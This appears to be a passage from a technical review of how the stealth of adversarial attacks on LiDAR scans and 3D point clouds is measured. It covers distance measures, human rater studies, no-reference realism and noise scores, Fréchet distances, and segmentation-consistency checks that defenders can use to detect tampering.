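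To test how far the measures agree, Zhang and colleagues attacked PointNet with 1,000 objects, repeating the attack with a different measure to minimise each time. One measure was the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. Unlike CD and HD, it compares each point's old position with its new one. Every version of the attack fooled the network on every object.

| Measure the attack minimised | L2 norm | CD (× 10⁻⁴) | HD (× 10⁻²) | Curvature difference (× 10⁻²) |
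|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 0.071 | 0.61 | 1.41 | 0.12 |
| CD | 0.507 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| HD | 0.576 | 1.58 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Curvature difference | 0.726 | 3.47 | 5.07 | 0.20 |
| All four | 0.337 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.11 |

Minimising CD instead of the L2 norm reduced the CD by about 40% but made the L2 norm seven times as large. Many points had probably slid along the surface to places near other original points, which adds little to the CD. Minimising HD gave the lowest HD but the largest curvature difference. Minimising the curvature difference gave the highest HD, almost 20 times the lowest. It also failed to give the smallest curvature difference, so the search was imperfect. Minimising all four measures together gave a compromise.

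An attack can be designed to score very well on a chosen measure, so a good score on that measure is weak evidence of stealth by itself. One version of the attack by Chen and colleagues chooses which points to change using a score that penalises CD, HD and the L2 norm. They then report the same three measures as evidence that the changes are hard to notice. An evaluation should include at least one measure that the attack did not minimise.

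### Whether distances predict what people notice

Zhang and colleagues write that attacks based on a single measure often produce changes that people can see, but they support this claim with pictures. Testing it requires both ratings from people and measured distances from the originals for the same altered objects.

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, collected both human scores and CD. A backdoor attack plants altered examples in the training data so that the trained network makes a chosen mistake whenever it meets the same kind of alteration, called the trigger. Gao and colleagues compared three triggers: a small ball of extra points near the object, a 10-degree rotation of the whole object, and their own smooth local warp. They showed 20 participants a mix of altered and unaltered objects and asked them to score how likely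 it was that some had been modified, from 1 (least likely) to 5. The table gives the average score, then the CD multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Ball | Rotation | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet10 | 4.8 / 1.16 | 2.8 / 0.12 | 2.2 / 0.47 |
| ModelNet40 | 4.9 / 1.14 | 1.9 / 0.13 | 2.4 / 0.52 |
| ShapeNetPart | 4.9 / 0.86 | 1.7 / 0.14 | 1.4 / 0.12 |

The ball had the highest CD in all three datasets, and participants found it the most suspicious, so CD identified the obvious case. It was less reliable for the two subtle triggers. On ModelNet10, the rotated objects had about a quarter of the CD of the warped ones, yet participants found them more suspicious. The CD of the rotated objects was also nearly the same in every dataset, while participants' scores for them ranged from 1.7 to 2.8.

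The study was small and its table of scores has no measure of spread, so the difference between 2.8 and 2.2 may be due to chance. The table also has no scores for unaltered objects, so we can't tell whether 2.2 differs from what an unaltered object would get.

Wen and colleagues ran a larger test with 128 people recruited online. In each trial, a participant saw an original object and two altered versions, one from GeoA³ and one from the method of Xiang and colleagues, and chose the version that looked more like the original. The order of the two versions was random, and no participant could do more than 30 trials. Participants chose the GeoA³ version in 82% of the 1,500 trials.

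That result shows which of two attacks looks closer to the original, but not whether people would notice either one, because participants never had to decide whether an object was genuine.

Results from Chen and colleagues allow a rough check on the distances. When they ran both attacks against PointNet on ModelNet40, GeoA³ had a higher CD (0.00066 against 0.00046) and L2 norm (1.36 against 0.77), but a far lower HD (0.0056 against 0.0375). Only HD would therefore have predicted the right winner. This fits the argument that people mainly notice spikes, although the comparison is loose because Wen and colleagues made the attacks aim for a particular wrong label, while Chen and colleagues accepted any wrong label.

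The most careful evidence comes from photographs. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) studied six attacks that change colours, textures or other content without a limit on the size of the change. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 genuine photographs and 50 altered by a single attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They saw one picture at a time, without the original beside it. For all six attacks, participants rated the altered pictures well below the genuine ones, although papers had often described such attacks as imperceptible. Even for the most convincing attack, altered pictures averaged −0.52 and genuine ones +0.59.

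Fazlija and colleagues then compared the ratings with 15 measures that, like CD and HD, score an altered item against its original. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure puts the pictures in the same order as the participants do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. TOPIQ, the best measure overall, rarely had a correlation above 0.3. Its correlation was highest for one of the six attacks, at 0.46, and slightly negative for another.

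The study also combined eight automatic scores into one ranking. Most of these scores compare whole collections of pictures instead of individual pairs. An attack that often recolours the entire picture came first in this ranking, although participants had given its pictures the lowest ratings.

That study used photographs rather than point clouds, and it did not test CD or HD. However, researchers have worked on measures of image quality for much longer, and some of the 15 were designed to match human judgement, so an average of nearest-neighbour distances is unlikely to do better on street scans. Triess and colleagues' study of whole scans points to the same conclusion, since experts rated some inaccurate scans almost as highly as genuine ones.

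### Running a rater study on LiDAR scans

An evaluator can directly test the claim that people would not notice an altered scan. The simplest design is a paired choice, in which a rater sees one genuine and one altered scan in random order and has to pick the altered one. A rater who cannot tell them apart will be right half the time. Unlike a rating scale, this design doesn't depend on how suspicious a rater is in general.

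The two scans should normally come from different streets, so the rater cannot compare the altered scan with its original. Both should also go through the same file conversions.

With 200 independent trials, the standard error at chance is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 7 points either side of 50%. Raters who pick the altered scan in 60% of trials are noticing something, but a rate of 52% is inconclusive because its interval runs from about 45% to 59%.

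That second result doesn't prove stealth. Fazlija and colleagues point out that failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, since a very small study would hardly ever find one. They use an equivalence test instead. The evaluator decides in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible, and the attack passes only if the data rule out anything larger. They set this margin at 0.2 points on their rating scale, and all six attacks failed the test.

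In a paired choice, the margin could be 10 percentage points either side of chance. If raters are guessing, a study with 200 trials has a little under an 80% chance of confirming that their accuracy is within that margin. With a margin of 5 points, the study would need about 860 trials for an 80% chance. Supporting a strong claim of stealth therefore takes a much larger study than showing that an attack is visible.

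These figures assume that the trials are independent, but 200 trials will usually come from far fewer people, some of whom are better at the task than others. If ten raters do 20 trials each, even a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same rater would widen the interval from 7 points to almost 10. Fazlija and colleagues account for this with a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between pictures.

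Raters also need to know what a genuine scan looks like, so they should probably be LiDAR experts, as in Triess and colleagues' study. A practice round with feedback, including examples of the attack, would make the test stricter. An engineer reviewing recorded data after an accident may well know which kinds of attack exist, so a claim of stealth should hold for people who know what to look for.

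Careless answers make an attack look stealthier than it is, because they push the result towards 50%. Fazlija and colleagues screened participants for colour blindness, which also matters for scans if the display uses colour to show height or distance. They then tested whether participants understood the task. Among the pictures to rate, they included three with obvious changes and three with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. They excluded anyone who failed two or more of these six checks. They invited 128 people to the first study and got usable answers from 74.

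The way a scan is displayed can determine whether raters notice that it was altered. If they view it from the sensor's position, a point that moves along its laser ray stays in the same place on the screen. A picture from that viewpoint would therefore hide the changes in range that many LiDAR attacks make, apart from any change in colour. Raters should be able to rotate the scan and zoom in, as an engineer would when reviewing a recording.

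The evaluator should draw the altered scans at random from those used to measure the damage, because hand-picked examples would show only that the attack sometimes looks convincing.

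## Scoring a scan when the original is not available

A defender cannot use these distances without the original scan, and asking people to rate each scan would take too long in a moving car. A program can instead compute a no-reference score from the received scan alone. Researchers built most of these scores for other purposes, usually to judge scans that a neural network had generated or repaired.

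### The LiDAR Quality Index

*DSLR* introduced the LiDAR Quality Index (LQI) alongside a network that removes movable objects from a scan and fills in the road and walls behind them. In the driving simulator CARLA, the researchers could record the same street with and without traffic and measure how far the network's output was from the true empty street. KITTI has no such pairs. Fewer than 7% of its scans are free of movable objects, and most of those come from places where the car recorded no traffic. The researchers therefore needed a score that didn't require a matching scan of the empty street.

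They adapted CNN-IQA, a 2014 network that predicts, without the original image, how people would rate a photograph's quality. However, they considered visual quality the wrong target for LiDAR, arguing that it would not align with human perception and that a repaired scan doesn't need to look good.

LQI estimates how much noise a scan contains. The researchers added normally distributed (Gaussian) noise to scans and trained a network to predict its variance. They varied the amount of noise during training and penalised the absolute difference between the predicted and actual variance. A lower score means less noise.

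The network slides 50 filters, each covering 7 by 5 cells, over the normalised range image. It keeps only the largest and smallest response from each filter, and two layers of 800 units turn these 100 values into the score. Extremes are a reasonable guide to Gaussian noise because they grow with its spread. The largest of 20,000 independent Gaussian errors is typically about four standard deviations above the mean.

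Scores from KITTI and CARLA are not comparable, because a separate model was trained on each dataset. The scores also have no physical unit, because the network measures noise after normalisation and the paper does not specify the scaling.

As evidence for the LQI, *DSLR* plots it against the Chamfer distance (CD) on CARLA scans and reports a positive correlation, but no coefficient. The adjacent plot uses scans with added Gaussian noise. If the LQI plot does too, a correlation is almost guaranteed, because the noise raises both measures. The appendix lists both measures for five reconstruction networks on CARLA, which allows another check.

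| Network | CD | LQI |
|---|---|---|
| DSLR | 1.00 | 3.350 |
| CHCP-AE | 4.05 | 3.720 |
| ADMG | 6.23 | 7.049 |
| CHCP-GAN | 8.19 | 3.519 |
| CHCP-VAE | 9.58 | 4.080 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.5, which could easily be due to chance with only five networks. DSLR's CD is about a quarter of CHCP-AE's, but its LQI is only 10% lower. CHCP-GAN has the second-best LQI and the second-worst CD.

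The KITTI results raise more doubt about using LQI as a test of stealth. According to the paper, CHCP-VAE failed to fill the gaps behind movable objects, while a version of DSLR adapted to KITTI did. The paper's pictures show the difference, but the two networks' LQI scores were 1.128 and 1.119, less than 1% apart.

### Treating moving objects as noise

Kumar and colleagues use LQI, a noise score, to support their claim of stealth. They count moving objects as noise and interpret a high LQI as a detectable deviation from the original.

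The training procedure in *DSLR* does not support that assumption. Most KITTI scans contain cars or other movable objects, and the researchers trained the network to predict only the noise they had added. The correct output for a scan of a street full of traffic with no added noise was therefore zero. Unless Kumar and colleagues trained their version differently, the network should have learned to treat cars as normal.

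The assumption also conflicts with their criteria for a good attack, which are a low LQI and a high share of points that a segmentation network labels as moving. If moving objects counted as noise, adding them would raise the LQI.

The index also cannot measure how far a scan deviates from the original, because the network never receives the original. A clean scan of a different street should still score well, and a genuine scan from a worn sensor might score poorly.

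### What LQI is likely to miss

The Gaussian noise in LQI's training data changes every range slightly and independently. False points usually form a compact surface, such as the back of a car, and change a few hundred ranges by several metres. A filter that responds to roughness may barely respond to a smooth false surface, except at its edges. LQI is probably better at detecting attacks that shift every point by a few centimetres, because those shifts look more like its training noise.

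A local change affects the score only if it alters the largest or smallest response in at least one of the 50 maps. Real streets contain many sharp jumps in range, for example from a lamp post to a building 40 metres behind it. If a false car produces weaker responses than these, all 100 values stay the same, and the altered scan gets the same score as the original. A single stray point, however, could change the score. The score would not show where the change was in either case.

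Part of the scan may not reach the network. *DSLR* keeps only 40 of the 64 rows of a range image, because it describes the outermost rings of a scan as noisy and uninformative. LQI probably uses the same grid, since it scores that network's output. If so, changes in the other 24 rows cannot affect the score.

An evaluator can test this directly by inserting recorded cars into genuine scans, with correct occlusion, and measuring how much the score changes. The evaluator then has to compare that change with the normal spread of scores. An LQI of 2 would mean little if genuine scans on the same route ranged from 1 to 3. The genuine scans used for comparison should come from the same sensor in similar streets and weather, after the same file conversions. The evaluator could then report how many altered scans score above the 99th percentile of the genuine ones. The LQI table by Kumar and colleagues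 has no row for unaltered scans, so readers cannot tell whether any of its values are unusual.

### A score for realism

Triess, Peter and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying point cloud realism through adversarially learned latent representations*, trained a network to recognise real LiDAR data in general instead of estimating one kind of noise. They wanted to judge generated scans automatically because rating studies with experts are slow and expensive. A year later, Triess, Rist and colleagues (2022), in *A Realism Metric for Generated LiDAR Point Clouds*, refined the method. The newer version has four steps:

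1. The program picks 2,048 points spread across the scan and finds the 20 nearest neighbours of each. A small network turns the shape of each neighbourhood into a list of numbers, called features.
2. The program picks 256 of those points and combines the features around each one, using its 10 nearest neighbours among the 2,048. This gives a description of 256 small regions.
3. A classifier gives each region three probabilities that add up to 1: that it looks like real data, like simulated data, or like neither ("miscellaneous").
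4. The program averages the probability of "real" over all 256 regions to get a score between 0 and 1 for the whole scan.

The regions are small so that the network learns how points lie on surfaces rather than how a street is laid out. The method uses a fixed number of neighbours rather than a fixed radius because LiDAR points get further apart with distance from the sensor.

The researchers took the real training scans from KITTI and nuScenes, another driving dataset. The simulated scans came from CARLA and from artificial scenes of simple shapes such as cubes and spheres. The miscellaneous examples were random noise and meaningless patterns.

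A classifier trained only on these examples might learn to recognise KITTI itself, for instance from its sensor's beam pattern, and would then be unreliable on real scans from anywhere else. To prevent this, the researchers added a second network during training, an adversary trained to identify the dataset from the same features. They reversed the sign of its training signal and multiplied it by 0.3 before passing it to the feature network, which therefore learned features that make the datasets hard to tell apart.

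The 2021 version used the adversary only for real data, while the 2022 version used a separate one for each category. A single adversary for all the data would also have hidden the category, because every dataset belongs to just one category. With the chosen weight, the classifier was right 93% of the time and the adversaries did only slightly better than guessing.

The method worked well on PandaSet, a set of real scans not used in its training. The results were less clear for simulated scans from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which scored about 60% simulated and 35% real. The high "real" scores came mainly from regions with cars, because the game's car models are detailed, so a detailed false car might also pass as real.

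In 2021, Triess and colleagues also compared the score with human judgement. The score ranked four methods of increasing a scan's resolution in the same order as experts did, whereas the CD and two other distances from the true scan did not. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because there were only four methods and the expert ranking came from the group's 2019 rating study, not from ratings of these scans. The 2022 comparison added a fifth method but provides no further evidence of agreement, because Triess and colleagues were unsure how people would rank that method and placed it according to its realism score.

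### Finding a local change

For a defender, the scores of individual regions are more useful than the average. Suppose a false car covers five of the 256 regions and lowers each one's probability of being real from 0.9 to 0. The average falls by less than 0.02, but the five regions stand out. When Triess and colleagues added Gaussian noise to part of a PandaSet scan, the regional scores showed which area was distorted.

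Genuine scans can also contain regions with low scores. The lowest scores in the 2021 tests came from a road with extreme changes in height, the overhanging branches of a large tree, and a dead end between steep hills. False alarms are more likely because each scan has many regions. If a threshold flagged 1% of genuine regions, and the regions were independent, about 92% of genuine scans would contain at least one flagged region. A defender would need a threshold that flags far fewer genuine regions, or could reject a scan only when several neighbouring regions are flagged.

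The method can only score places that contain points, so it cannot score the gap left by an attack that removes a car, although the points around the gap might look unusual. Triess and colleagues warn that the score becomes unreliable where data is very sparse, for example more than 100 metres from the sensor.

Realism scores can be misleading for simulated scans. Adding a few centimetres of Gaussian noise to the ranges in CARLA scans raised their "real" score, because perfectly clean ranges are a sign of simulation. With much more noise, the "miscellaneous" score became the highest. An attack that slightly roughens a simulated scan could therefore make it look more realistic than the original. Evaluators who use simulated data should add realistic sensor noise before they run the attack.

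A high realism score also doesn't show that the scan depicts the street in front of the car. A genuine recording of another street should score just as well, since the method is designed to ignore the scene's layout and the scan's source dataset. A car copied in from another genuine scan would probably pass too, unless its edges or the spacing of its points looked wrong in its new position.

### Realism and segmentation

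Triess and colleagues also tested whether more realistic scans make better training data. They reduced the resolution of KITTI scans, restored it with five methods, and trained segmentation networks on each restored version. They tested the networks on genuine KITTI scans using mean intersection over union (mean IoU). For each class, IoU is the number of points in that class in both the network's predictions and the true labels, divided by the number in that class in at least one of them. Mean IoU is the average over all classes.

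One network reached a mean IoU of 51.4% after training on the original scans. Training on the restored version with the highest realism score gave 49.1%, while the other four restored versions gave between 41.5% and 48.8%. A second network showed a similar trend, but its results hardly varied between versions. The restored version with the highest realism score also scored slightly higher than the original KITTI scans, so small differences in the score are not good evidence that a scan is genuine.

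This link concerns how useful scans are for training. It does not mean that a segmentation network will label a realistic scan correctly. An attacker wants a scan that looks real but that the network mislabels, and neither paper tested the score on such scans.

### A score for usefulness

Zhang and Eskandarian (2024), in *Image-Guided Outdoor LiDAR Perception Quality Assessment for Autonomous Driving*, measure how useful a scan is to an object detector. Their score, IGO-PQA, starts from camera images taken at the same time as the scan. A program calculates how much each pixel stands out from its surroundings, which is called saliency, and raises the value on objects that people have labelled, such as cars. It then projects the LiDAR points onto the images and calculates a value for each point i:

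Sᵢ = (rᵢ / d) × Iᵢ

Here rᵢ is the point's distance from the sensor, d is the largest distance in the dataset, and Iᵢ is the saliency at that place in the image. Distant points count for more because the sensor captures fewer of them. The program spreads each value over the surrounding area, sums the results, and rescales the totals so that scores within a dataset run from 0 to 100.

This calculation needs human labels, so it cannot run in a moving car. Zhang and Eskandarian therefore trained a network to predict the score from the LiDAR points alone. Its predictions correlated with the calculated scores at 0.86 on nuScenes and 0.97 on Waymo. These correlations measure only how well the network reproduces the formula. No people rated the scans in the study, so it did not test whether the score agrees with human judgement. It also did not include altered scans.

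To check the formula itself, the researchers divided nuScenes scans into groups with low, medium and high scores and ran four object detectors on each group. With the detector VISTA, average precision for pedestrians rose from 0.67 in the low group to 0.71 in the medium group and 0.82 in the high group. Most other results followed this pattern, with exceptions such as PointPillars, which was worst at finding barriers in the high group. That group was also small, with about 2% of all the cars.

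The predicted score would be a poor test for tampering. Scans of narrow streets with many points on walls tend to score low even when nothing is wrong with them. Adding a convincing fake car might even raise the score, because scans that clearly capture vehicles and pedestrians tend to score well.

### Comparing whole collections

Researchers who generate LiDAR scans often compare the whole collection with a collection of real ones. The most common scores of this kind are Fréchet distances. A neural network turns every scan into a list of features, and the evaluator calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in each collection. The covariance describes how widely the features spread and how they vary together. The distance between the real collection (r) and the generated one (g) is then:

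F = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A distance of zero means the two collections have the same mean and covariance. The original version, the Fréchet Inception Distance, uses features from a network trained on photographs. The Fréchet point cloud distance uses features from PointNet, and the Fréchet Range Image Distance (FRID) uses those from a network that processes range images.

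Another approach compares histograms. The evaluator lays a grid over the ground, calculates the share of points in each cell, and measures how much the shares differ between the two collections. This requires no neural network, but the result depends heavily on where the scans were taken. Genuine scans of a motorway would differ greatly from genuine scans of a narrow street.

None of these scores can show that a single scan is genuine. One scan has no covariance, so a defender cannot calculate the full Fréchet distance for it. If one scan in a collection of 1,024 is false, it moves the mean by only 1/1,024 of its own deviation from the others. The first term of the Fréchet formula squares this shift, so the false scan adds only about a millionth of its squared deviation to that term. A collection can therefore score very well even if a few of its scans are obviously false.

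### Scans that never had an original

A diffusion model generates data by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step until a plausible result remains. Some attacks that use such a model still have an original to compare against. The attack in *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a clean point cloud of a single object and uses a version of the CD to keep the result close to it, so evaluators can measure the distance between the two in the usual way.

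*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (Bouras, Makris and colleagues, 2026) generates whole street scans instead. Its model takes a label map, which specifies what each cell of the range image should show (road, car, building and so on), and produces a matching scan in 50 steps. In the later steps, the attack steers the scan towards one that CENet, a segmentation network, labels wrongly. The label maps come from real KITTI scans, but the generated scan is not an altered copy of any recording.

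Without the original, the researchers can still generate a scan for comparison. They run the model again from the same random noise and label map with the steering turned off, then measure the CD between the two scans. This shows how much the steering changed, but because both scans are artificial, a small distance doesn't show that either resembles a recording. A defender also couldn't make this comparison, because they would have neither the starting noise nor the unsteered scan.

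To measure realism, the researchers calculate the FRID between 1,024 generated scans and 1,024 real ones. They take the features from a separate segmentation network, RangeNet++, so that the attack does not optimise against the network used to measure realism. They also test two standard attacks, FGSM (one step) and SegPGD (20 steps), which alter the range images after the model has generated them and limit the change to each cell. The table shows how much each network's mean IoU fell relative to its result on generated scans without an attack.

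| Attack | Loss, CENet | Loss, RangeNet++ | CD | FRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 106.9 |
| Steered generation, weak | 25.7% | 18.7% | 0.52 | 98.6 |
| Steered generation, medium | 46.8% | 40.1% | 1.02 | 108.6 |
| Steered generation, strong | 64.2% | 58.4% | 1.38 | 136.1 |
| SegPGD, limit 0.004 | 53.3% | 21.7% | 0.10 | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, limit 0.016 | 91.6% | 60.0% | 0.18 | 107.8 |
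| FGSM, limit 0.120 | 63.2% | 77.5% | 2.39 | 207.5 |

Scans from the weak version of the steered attack have a better FRID than scans without any attack. Bouras and colleagues describe the two values as statistically indistinguishable, which suggests that differences of about eight points may be meaningless. One of the most damaging attacks, SegPGD with a limit of 0.016, cut CENet's performance by over 90% but raised the FRID by less than one point.

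These results also weaken the case for the new attack. The paper argues that the attack affects RangeNet++ more than SegPGD does at similar realism, based on comparing the medium version with SegPGD at a limit of 0.004. At a limit of 0.016, SegPGD damages both networks more than the medium version does and has a slightly better FRID. The paper also claims that the attack's scans look realistic, but it supports this with a picture of one scene, not a rating study.

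The choice of feature network affects the conclusion too. In a second experiment, the researchers swapped the two networks, using RangeNet++ to steer the attack and CENet to supply the features. The attack was about as strong as the medium version in the table, but it raised the FRID from 1.43 to 1.97. That is an increase of 38%, compared with less than 2% in the first experiment. The paper describes both results as close to the baseline.

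That baseline may be far from real data. Even without an attack, CENet reached a mean IoU of only 9.2% on the generated scans and RangeNet++ reached 18.9%, and the researchers acknowledge that both networks do better on real scans. The table gives no FRID between two sets of real scans, so a reader cannot judge how large 106.9 is. An evaluator should therefore test whether an observer can tell the model's ordinary output from a real scan before testing whether the observer notices the attack.

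## Checking the altered scan with a segmentation network

A noise or realism score does not identify the objects in a scan. A segmentation network labels every point, so it can reveal that part of a wall now looks like a car. Not all uses of these labels test stealth. Kumar and colleagues, for example, count the points labelled as dynamic to confirm that their attack added something. An evaluator with the original scan can compare the labels before and after an attack, while a defender with only the received scan can check whether its labels contradict each other.

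### Counting dynamic points

The Dynamic Segmentation Ratio (DSR) is the share of a scan's points that a network labels as dynamic:

DSR = (points labelled dynamic) / (all points in the scan)

The labels come from a classifier that marks each point in a scan as static or dynamic. It is trained on scans in which every point is correctly labeled. *DSLR*, an earlier paper with the same first author as SLACK, describes such a classifier based on a U-Net. A U-Net compresses an image to capture the wider scene, then restores it to full size using fine detail saved from the earlier layers.

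*DSLR* counts any point on a movable object as dynamic, including points on parked cars. Kumar and colleagues at one stage describe their labels as separating stationary from non-stationary points, which would exclude parked cars. In one KITTI recording (run 0), 8.82% of the points lay on movable objects that were standing still and 0.09% on objects that were moving. In another (run 1), the figures were 0% and 0.8%. Run 0 therefore has about eleven times the dynamic share of run 1 if parked cars count, but run 1 has about nine times that of run 0 if they don't.

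Kumar and colleagues want a high DSR because they take a low one to mean that the attack failed to insert new dynamic content. Kumar (2025) gives the same interpretation in a doctoral thesis, *Learning-based Solutions for LiDAR Navigation under Constrained Environments*. DSR therefore measures whether the attack made its intended change, not whether anyone would notice. A scan full of obviously false vehicles would still have a high DSR. In the SLACK paper's comparison, one rival method matched or beat SLACK's DSR on both KITTI and CARLA, although it had the worst noise score on both.

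DSR is also an incomplete check on the insertion. The ratio stays the same if an attack removes a real car and adds a false one of the same size, and it rises if the attack distorts a hedge's points enough that the classifier labels them as a pedestrian. An evaluator who knows which points the attack changed should check how the classifier labels those points.

### Why untouched scans need a DSR too

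A high DSR can also reveal the attack, since a defender can calculate it for every incoming scan. At ten scans per second, the number of dynamic points usually changes gradually. Suppose a car 20 metres away returns 500 points and approaches at 20 metres per second. In the next scan it is 2 metres closer and returns about 620 points, because the number grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance. In a scan of 100,000 points, those 120 extra points raise the DSR by 0.12 percentage points. A false car of 1,000 points that appears from one scan to the next would raise it by up to one percentage point.

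The result that confirms a successful insertion is therefore also a warning to the defender. It isn't conclusive, because a real van can emerge from behind a building just as suddenly. If the attack has altered every scan since the start of the drive, there is no jump to find, and the defender would have to know what is normal for the street. That varies widely. In the nine KITTI recordings that *DSLR* lists, the average share of points on movable objects ranges from under 1% to about 10%, so a DSR of 8% would be very strange in only some of them.

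A DSR for altered scans alone is therefore hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues report 0.48 for their attack on KITTI but give no value for untouched scans. Evaluators should report the DSR of the same scans before and after the attack, and the usual change between consecutive genuine scans. If an attack regenerates the whole scan, they should also run the regenerating network with the attack turned off. The network's small reconstruction errors might change some labels by themselves, and without this check the evaluator would count those changes as inserted content.

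### Comparing labels before and after

An evaluator who has the original scan can segment both scans and compare the labels point by point. Triess and colleagues note that label-based evaluations need either annotated data or a matching target, which researchers who generate scans in bulk often lack. Comparing the two scans' labels needs no human annotation, because the network's labels for the original serve as the reference.

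The evaluator should use a network that the attack did not target, because with the targeted network, low agreement might only show that the attack worked. If the attack moves points without adding or removing any, the evaluator can match each point with its old position. Otherwise, the evaluator can compare the two range images cell by cell and treat "no return" as an extra class.

Let nᵢⱼ be the number of points with label i in the original and label j in the altered scan, and N the total number of points. Then:

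agreement = Σᵢ nᵢᵢ / N

overlap for class i = nᵢᵢ / (Σⱼ nᵢⱼ + Σⱼ nⱼᵢ − nᵢᵢ)

The overlap is the intersection over union (IoU) from the previous section, computed with the network's labels for the original scan instead of the true labels. The table shows invented counts for a scan of 10,000 points with three classes.

| Label in the original (invented counts) | Road in altered scan | Building in altered scan | Car in altered scan | Total |
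|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 5,940 | 40 | 20 | 6,000 |
| Building | 30 | 3,390 | 180 | 3,600 |
| Car | 10 | 190 | 200 | 400 |
| Total | 5,980 | 3,620 | 400 | 10,000 |

The labels agree on 9,530 points, or 95.3%. The overlap is 98% for road and 89% for buildings, but only 33% for cars (200 of the 600 points that have the car label in at least one scan). Half of the original car points have lost that label, and 200 points elsewhere have gained it. The DSR does not detect this change because cars make up 4% of the points in both scans. The overall agreement barely reflects it because road and buildings account for nearly all the points. Evaluators should therefore report the overlap for each class, especially for small classes such as pedestrians.

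As with distances, pairs of genuine scans from a parked car can provide a baseline. A car overlap of 33% is clearly abnormal if the usual value for such pairs is 90%, but it hardly stands out if the usual value is 40%.

Even with a baseline, low agreement can mean that the attack changed the shapes in the scan or that it also fooled the second network. High agreement suggests that the scan still shows much the same street, but the attack may have exploited a weakness that only the targeted network has. In that case, a defender who runs both networks could notice that they contradict each other.

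Bouras and colleagues showed how much this depends on the attack. They targeted CENet, left RangeNet++ untargeted, and measured each network's IoU against the label map used to generate the scan.

| Attack | Cars, CENet | Cars, RangeNet++ | Road, CENet | Road, RangeNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 69% | 66% | 66% |
| SegPGD, limit 0.004 | 4% | 67% | 51% | 31% |
| SegPGD, limit 0.016 | 0% | 58% | 3% | 14% |
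| Steered generation, medium | 6% | 31% | 48% | 25% |

Under the weaker SegPGD attack, CENet missed nearly all the cars while RangeNet++ labelled them almost as well as before, so the two networks' labels must have differed for most of them. But the same attack halved RangeNet++'s score for road, a larger drop than on CENet, the network it targeted. The steered attack worsened both networks' results in both classes. Comparing labels with a second network can therefore help detect some attacks in some classes, but the second network may make the same mistake as the first.

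### Checking whether the labels contradict each other

A defender without the original scan can test whether the network gives the same place the same label when it receives different parts of the altered scan. The idea comes from *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018), which applied it to photographs. A segmentation network uses each pixel's surroundings to choose its label. An attacker tunes the changes to work on the whole picture, so the changes may lose their effect when the network receives only part of it.

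The check works as follows:

1. The program cuts two random overlapping squares from the picture, each 512 pixels wide and offset from the other by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction.
2. The network segments each square separately.
3. The program compares the two sets of labels in the overlapping area, using the mean IoU over the classes found there.
4. It repeats this for up to 50 pairs of squares and averages the results.
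5. It flags the picture if the average is below a threshold, which the researchers set from the lowest values they found in genuine pictures.

Xiao and colleagues tested the check on street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset, with two networks and two attacks. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random altered picture looks less consistent than a random genuine one, so guessing would give 50%. For one attack, a single pair of squares gave an AUC of 92% to 97%. With five or more pairs, the AUC was 100% for both attacks.

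They also tested an attacker who knows about the check and tunes the changes to work on randomly chosen squares as well as on the whole picture. The AUC stayed close to 100%, probably because the attacker cannot predict which squares the defender will choose. A simpler check, which compares the labels before and after blurring the picture, did as well against ordinary attacks, but its AUC fell to 0% in some tests against an informed attacker, meaning that the altered pictures looked more consistent than the genuine ones.

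The attacks in these tests were unusually ambitious. On Cityscapes, they were designed to make the network's labels for the whole street form a drawing of Hello Kitty or all belong to a single class. An attack that only hides one pedestrian might barely change the average consistency, so a defender would have to check the least consistent area and accept more false alarms, as with regional realism scores.

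The method also needs changes for LiDAR, since a 512 by 512 square doesn't fit in a typical range image of 64 rows and 1,024 columns. The defender could use horizontally overlapping sections that keep all 64 rows, but they should not be too narrow, since Xiao and colleagues warn that small crops reduce accuracy even on genuine pictures. A spinning sensor also allows a test that ordinary photographs don't. The first and last columns of the range image show adjacent directions, but the network receives them at opposite edges. The defender can start the range image at a different angle, segment the scan again, and check whether the labels stay the same.

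Repeated passes could also use small random changes, such as dropping 2% of the points each time. For each point, the defender counts how often the network chooses each class and calculates the entropy:

H = −Σⱼ vⱼ log vⱼ

vⱼ is the share of passes in which the point received label j. If all ten passes agree, H is 0. If five give "car" and five give "building", H is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). Xiao and colleagues calculated the same quantity from random crops and found that, in genuine photographs, it was highest along the edges of objects. The same is probably true of LiDAR scans, so a defender should compare edge points with edge points in genuine scans rather than with points in the middle of a wall.

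Another check takes less computation because it needs only one pass through the network. Neighbouring points at nearly the same range usually lie on the same surface, so the defender can count how many such pairs have different labels. Genuine scans contain some of these pairs, for instance where the road meets the pavement, but scattered labelling errors would add many more.

All these checks look for signs that the changes have disrupted the network's labelling. If an attack adds a convincing false car, the network should label it as a car in every crop and every pass, and give neighbouring points on it the same label, because that label fits the false points. Detecting such a car requires other evidence, such as whether the laser could have recorded it or whether it moves plausibly over time.

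### When the segmentation network is wrong

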